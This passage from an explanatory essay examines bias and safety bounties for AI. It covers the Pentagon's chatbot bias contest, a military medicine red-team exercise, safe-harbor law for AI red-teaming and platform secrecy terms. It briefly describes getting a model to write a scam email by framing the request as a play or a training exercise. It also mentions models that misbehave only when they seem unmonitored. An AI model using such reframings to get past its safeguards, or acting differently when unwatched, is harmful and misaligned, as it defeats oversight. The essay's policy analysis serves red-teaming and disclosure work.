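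By the second round, Hoodlet had moved toward this method, holding most factors constant and varying the one he wanted to test. His later findings may therefore be much stronger than his statistic indicates, but his post doesn't include the paired results, so outsiders can't check them. The Algorithmic Justice League had recommended that organizers guarantee some form of public disclosure (Smith, 2022, *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*). If the Pentagon had released the prompts and answers, other researchers could have run these comparisons.

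### The military medicine exercise

The CDAO had said that a second bias bounty would "soon follow". In the fall of 2024 it held an exercise in military medicine, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit led by Rumman Chowdhury, ran the exercise. Chowdhury had headed the team behind Twitter's contest.

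More than 200 people, including clinicians and health analysts from the military, tested three popular language models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. They used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. The tests produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025).

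This design had advantages over the public contest. A doctor is more likely than a hacker to notice that a summary has left out an important symptom, and using three models let the organizers compare them. But the public learned very little. A Pentagon spokesperson said the findings included bias "related to demographics" but declined to name the models, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes biases*. The spokesperson said the organizers had masked the names to prevent bias during the evaluation, which is a good reason to hide them from the testers but doesn't explain why they should stay secret afterward. The figure of 800 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations the participants had or how many findings were serious.

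No available source identifies this exercise as the promised second bounty. The Department of Defense describes the spring contest as an earlier exercise in the same testing program, and mentions a financial bounty only for that contest. The medical staff volunteered, and there is no mention of prizes. Kucenko and colleagues searched for information about the second bounty and found none. It probably never took place, at least in public.

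The Pentagon promised that the medical exercise would lead to benchmark datasets for evaluating future products. The CDAO told DefenseScoop in January 2025 that it was producing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own crowdsourced tests. The Pentagon appears to have released neither, though both may exist for internal use. The downloads on the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page include a generative AI toolkit and a lexicon, but apparently no crowdsourcing playbook. A later Federation of American Scientists policy memo, *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, argues that the Pentagon still lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks.

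There is no public sign that the CDAO has held another crowdsourced exercise of this kind since. Military medicine has begun to use related technology. Between October 31 and December 11, 2025, the Defense Health Agency released a tool that records and analyzes clinical conversations on a limited basis, according to the Military Health System. It is not publicly known whether the earlier findings influenced that tool.

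### Who should run bias bounties?

In November 2024, Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties and found only five programs, all from American organizations. They published the survey in October 2025.

| Program | Year | What participants worked on | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Harms from an image-cropping model | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers | 2022 | Building a model to label synthetic faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age | $16,000 |
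| Pentagon | 2024 | Bias in an open-source chatbot | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd AI Bias Assessment | 2024 | Bias in customers' language models | Set by each customer |
| Humane Intelligence | 2024 | Three contests, on chatbot failures, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 per contest |

Even five may be too high a count, since some of these contests asked people to build models or improve datasets rather than find bias in an existing product. Twitter was the only company in the survey that had run a bias bounty on its own AI tool. Forrester, a market research firm, had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022.

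Companies have less reason to pay people to find bias than to find security flaws. After Twitter's contest, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch argued that the people harmed by biased algorithms are not paying customers and that regulators do little to enforce the rules. A company may also fear that a bounty will look like an admission of guilt, or that a finding will force it to rebuild or withdraw a model.

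Some critics think companies shouldn't own these programs. In 2023 Nathan Dennler, one of the survey's authors, and other researchers reported on a workshop about harms from AI to queer people. They saw a conflict of interest when a company runs a bounty on its own system, because the company controls the resources and has little incentive to act on what people tell it. Hiring an outside platform doesn't remove the conflict, because the company is the platform's customer. Taking part can also be risky for the people whose experience matters most, who may have to reveal their sexuality or read abusive material.

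The workshop also raised the problem that people may run a bounty on a system without ever considering whether the system should exist. For example, a bounty on a model that guesses people's sexual orientation from their photos might reward someone for showing that it is less accurate for bisexual women. The company could then make it more accurate for them, though they might reasonably prefer that nobody used it.

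Dennler and colleagues concluded that bounties "cannot be effective" unless the affected communities own them. Twitter's contest is evidence against that claim, because the company ran it and it found harms the company had missed. Hoodlet's experience supports a weaker version, since the client could reject his findings without giving a reason. Community ownership would help with that, but a community group would still need prize money. It could test a public chatbot without permission, but would need access to private systems such as an employer's hiring software.

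In 2022, Ira Globus-Harris, Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth published another proposal, which would leave less to the organizer's judgment. A hunter identifies a group for which a model performs badly and submits a replacement model that does better for that group. The organizer tests the replacement on data the hunter hasn't seen. If it passes, an algorithm combines it with the old model in a way that lowers errors for the group without raising them for others.

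The organizer can base the payment on the size of the group multiplied by the size of the improvement. Cutting the error rate from 30 to 10 percent for a group that makes up 2 percent of people then earns the same as cutting it from 10 to 9 percent for a group that makes up 40 percent. The Algorithmic Justice League's objection applies again, because a hunter must reduce errors much more for a small group to earn the same reward. The method also needs data with known correct answers, which may not exist for a question such as who would make a good officer.

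Kucenko and colleagues still favor wider use of bias bounties. They want organizers to publish their scoring rules and the winners' scores, and to make it easier for people without technical training to enter, since most known winners have had quantitative backgrounds. According to its *Bias Bounty* page, Humane Intelligence is moving its contests to Zindi, a data science platform with users in more than 185 countries, to reach more people. The organization also expects standardized screening and scoring to lower its costs.

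The best argument for using bias bounties more widely is that people can think of groups and situations that a standard test leaves out. In a trial of the Globus-Harris method with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated searches did better than teams that used automation alone. An automated test that varied only names and sex would not have revealed how the Pentagon's chatbot treated pregnant women. Once a participant finds such a problem, researchers can use matched prompts to measure how often it occurs.

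## Can bounties make AI systems safer?

A year before Twitter's contest, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) urged AI developers to try paying outsiders for reports of bias and safety problems. At the time, outsiders had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. Journalists and civil society groups had exposed many of the known cases, and some users had complained on social media.

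### The case for paying outsiders

A bounty can get far more people to look for a problem than a developer could hire. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and any one tester has a 2 percent chance of finding it in a week. A team of five has about a 10 percent chance of finding it, while a crowd of 200 has a 98 percent chance.

This assumes that the testers search independently, but many will try the same well-known tricks. The variety of testers matters as well as their number. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that outside researchers found in released models, including some involving languages with little training text, which two hundred testers writing only in English would have missed.

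Outsiders are also freer to report faults that embarrass the developer. An employee who finds a serious fault a week before a release has to argue for a delay with the people who set her salary, while a bounty hunter is paid for finding it. Because the company pays for results, it doesn't have to guess in advance who will be good at finding faults.

Bounties have long been used in security, and *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) credits them with making systems more secure and relations between companies and researchers less hostile. Brundage and colleagues more cautiously call the millions of dollars in rewards "some evidence" that people will report problems directly if companies pay them. The payments show that companies find the reports worth buying, but not how much safer the systems became.

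Brundage and colleagues also warn that a bounty program can't guarantee safety, security or fairness by itself. Some faults are hard to find even with a reward, and there may be too few hunters to provide much assurance. They claim only that bounties might bring AI systems more scrutiny than they would otherwise get. That is easy to accept, but scrutiny makes a system safer only if the developer can act on what the hunters find.

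### Flaws without a clean fix

Suppose a tester gets a model to write a convincing scam email by asking for it as dialogue in a play. The developer pays her and trains the model to refuse. The next tester then gets the same email by asking for it as a training exercise for bank staff. It is then unclear what the developer gained from the first payment.

The developer got some information about how its safeguards fail. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer might pay for this even without a ready fix, because accurate documentation is valuable to the system's users. The developer can also add both prompts to the tests for its next model and delay the release if the failures are serious enough.

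OpenAI's public safety bounty pays only for problems with a clear fix, so OpenAI misses some of this information. A developer that doesn't want to pay for repeated rewordings of the same attack could instead hold a short contest with a fixed prize pool, as Twitter did, and reward only new methods of attack.

Bounties work best for faults that an outsider can trigger and demonstrate fairly quickly. They are much less suited to finding misbehavior that occurs once in a million tasks, or only when a model's inputs suggest that it isn't being monitored. Longpre and colleagues point out that rigorous testing often requires access to a model's internal workings, to a version without safety training, and to a copy that doesn't change during the study. A researcher with an ordinary account may not be able to tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A developer could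 give vetted hunters more access, but the program would then be closer to a commissioned evaluation.

### Legal protection for researchers

Even a generous reward won't attract many researchers if they fear a lawsuit. Two American laws cause most of the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

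Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, runs disclose.io, a project that offers standard safe harbor wording for companies to copy into their disclosure policies. Sources date its start to 2014, 2016 or 2018, probably because it grew out of earlier efforts, including one by Bugcrowd and the law firm CipherLaw. If many companies use the same text, hackers don't need to work out a new legal document for each target.

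These promises were written for security research, and AI safety research often falls outside them. Longpre and colleagues found that the main developers' terms of service prohibited jailbreaks and other common tests. Existing safe harbors mostly covered traditional security flaws, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre's team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, for example, repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material.

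They therefore proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed a reasonable disclosure policy, and it would no longer be the only judge of their good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, it would protect their accounts from suspension. An automatic filter can't tell a researcher who sends a model 500 requests for scam emails from a scammer, and a promise not to sue won't restore her account. Developers could let universities or nonprofits approve research accounts in advance, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal.

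Scammers might call themselves researchers to claim the protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that it would depend on what people did, judged afterward, so someone who sent the emails to real victims would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a developer has to decide whether to block someone before it knows what she will do with the answers.

OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but the researchers still found its limits unclear.

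The US government has moved more slowly. In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from Section 1201. Suzy Wilson, an official there, said the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, who heads the office, blamed the researchers' difficulties on companies' control of their platforms, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports.

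The refusal helped researchers in one way, because the office said that Section 1201 does not prohibit jailbreak prompts, prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around limits on the number of requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that researchers could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, or under Section 1201 if they break encryption for purposes other than security. The office has since begun its next round of exemptions. Supporters' first comments are due on December 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

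The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, 2026).

HackerOne published its own AI safe harbor in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action over good-faith AI research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues a claim, according to HackerOne (2026). Adoption is voluntary, and the promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the imaginary shop's chatbot runs on another developer's model, the shop can authorize tests of its chatbot, but the developer could still suspend the tester's account.

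A flaw in that model could affect hundreds of other companies too. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), 34 specialists, including Ellis and HackerOne staff, called for legal protection, a standard form for reporting AI flaws, and a center that would pass each report to every affected company. Researchers often tell only one developer or nobody, according to Johnson in *Responsible AI regulation supporting independent researchers*. The paper also urges governments buying AI to favor systems that outsiders have tested.

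In a post on the paper, Bugcrowd recommended that developers extend their bounties to safety and ethical problems and named its own platform as a place to handle the reports. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets likewise cite HackerOne's work for Anthropic as a model. Both companies would gain business if developers took this advice. But the case for legal protection doesn't depend on these companies, and academics with no commercial stake had made it a year earlier.

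### The platform's conflict of interest

In early 2020, a researcher reported through Bugcrowd that an attacker on the same local network could take over a viewer's Netflix account by stealing the session cookie, the data that keeps the viewer logged in. Ars Technica reported that March that Bugcrowd had ruled the attack out of scope, then tried to stop the researcher from publishing it. As the researcher saw it, Netflix had rejected his report but still wanted him to keep quiet. Bugcrowd based its position on its disclosure terms, which required permission to publish even a rejected report.

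Bugcrowd's rule has some merit, because an out-of-scope flaw can still endanger the customer's users if attackers learn about it. But the rule set no deadline. If a company never intends to fix a flaw, permanent secrecy protects the company's reputation and leaves its users exposed.

Companies reject most of the reports that hackers submit. Netflix received nearly 8,000 unique reports from 2016 onward and paid for 845 of them, or about one in ten, according to SecurityWeek. Netflix later moved its program from Bugcrowd to HackerOne and promised better triage, but there is no public evidence that the dispute caused the move.

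Other bounty platforms drew the same complaint. In April 2020 the trade publication CSO reported that the platforms had begun selling researchers' silence to companies. Katie Moussouris, HackerOne's former chief policy officer, who later criticized OpenAI's secrecy rule, called this a "perversion" of bug reporting, according to an extract in Schneier's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*. Palant had already complained in *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it* (2018) that hackers in private programs on Bugcrowd and HackerOne usually couldn't even mention that the programs existed.

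CSO described how the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh avoided these terms. He found a flaw in Zoom's video software and turned down the bounty because it came with a nondisclosure agreement. He gave Zoom 90 days to fix the flaw and published his findings when it didn't. Zoom fixed it after the bad publicity, according to the copy of the article on dotat.at. Schneier (2025), in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, argues that giving companies time to fix flaws in private works only if researchers can threaten to publish. A hacker who accepts permanent secrecy in return for a bounty can no longer make that threat.

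Platforms have a reason to treat hackers well, since they would have nothing to sell without them. But any one customer matters more to a platform than any one hacker. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives* (2023) describes hackers who are uncertain about their rewards and often disappointed by the responses they get, and the researchers Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens portray them in *Bounty Everything* as gig workers with little job security. Secrecy weakens their position further by making it harder for them to compare how a platform has treated them.

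The conflict is more serious for safety and bias bounties because the customer often has to decide whether there is a flaw at all. Netflix could hardly deny that a stolen cookie opened an account, but the Pentagon's contest showed that a customer can easily decide an answer isn't biased without giving a reason.

A sensible program would let researchers publish after a fixed period, or immediately if it rejects their reports as harmless. It could make an exception for material such as instructions for biological weapons and have someone other than the customer decide when the exception applies. Anthropic's disclosure policy does some of this. It supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop.

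### Reports written by AI

In October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty program. It blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Intel now takes reports through a program that pays no bounties, reportedly for the same reason.

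Suppose someone uses AI to file 1,000 reports at almost no cost, and 1 percent of them are valid findings worth $250 each. He earns $2,500. If each of the other 990 reports takes half an hour to disprove, the company spends 495 hours on them.

GitHub, whose program is on HackerOne, has tried to change this calculation. Since July 27, 2026, newcomers who lack a good enough record on HackerOne can make only up to four initial submissions. The man with 1,000 reports could then expect to earn $10, unless he opened more accounts. GitHub also introduced fixed rewards and a permanent invitation-only program, according to GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026):

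| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bounty rates by at least half and moved its top rewards to a VIP tier, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. Hackers qualify for the higher VIP rates with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Newcomers can still take part, but someone who makes a single brilliant discovery now earns far less for it. This weakens one of the best arguments for bounties, that they pay for the result no matter who produces it.

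Limits on submissions make more sense than a ban on AI because, as Arntz points out, an AI-assisted report can be valid and people can also write bad reports without AI. He suggests that companies let AI check the reports first and send engineers only those it can confirm.

Automated checking could work quite well for reports about a model's behavior. These reports consist largely of prompts, so a computer can replay them 100 times and count the failures. A person may still have to decide whether the behavior is harmful, but wouldn't waste time on prompts that don't work.

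### What people can still find

Bugcrowd has long argued that human hackers find flaws that automated tools cannot. Its 2020 edition of *Inside the Mind of a Hacker*, a regular report on the people who use its platform, drew on 3,493 survey responses and a year of platform activity. In announcing it, Bugcrowd said that experienced hackers recognize real risks without "all of the false positives that typically come with AI-powered solutions". This was a reasonable claim about the tools of 2020, but the survey recorded the views of working hackers, who had an obvious interest in the answer, and it couldn't measure how many flaws people and machines each find.

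The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, measured how many software flaws machines could find. Seven teams built systems that searched real open-source software without human help. The organizers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. In the final, the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent of the planted flaws.

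DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and noted that bounties range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is a little unfair to bounties, because a company pays a bounty only for a valid flaw, while a task can cost $152 and find nothing. The figure also apparently leaves out the cost of developing the systems. But the price of a bounty leaves out triage and the unpaid hours of hackers who found nothing. Even if a machine's finding cost ten times as much, it would still be well below GitHub's new public reward for a medium flaw.

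The contest is now more than a year old, and later evidence also shows that automated tools can find serious software flaws. Anthropic's models have produced tens of thousands of candidate flaws, and Arntz reports that Google and Microsoft are using AI to find many more vulnerabilities in their own products.

None of this evidence is about bias or harmful behavior, where judges have no planted flaw to check answers against. Researchers have also automated parts of the search for these problems, and a program can try thousands of jailbreaks overnight. But people may still ask questions that a routine search leaves out, as the winner of the Pentagon's contest did about pregnancy. A developer that can run the routine searches itself would do better to spend its bounty money on people who ask such questions.
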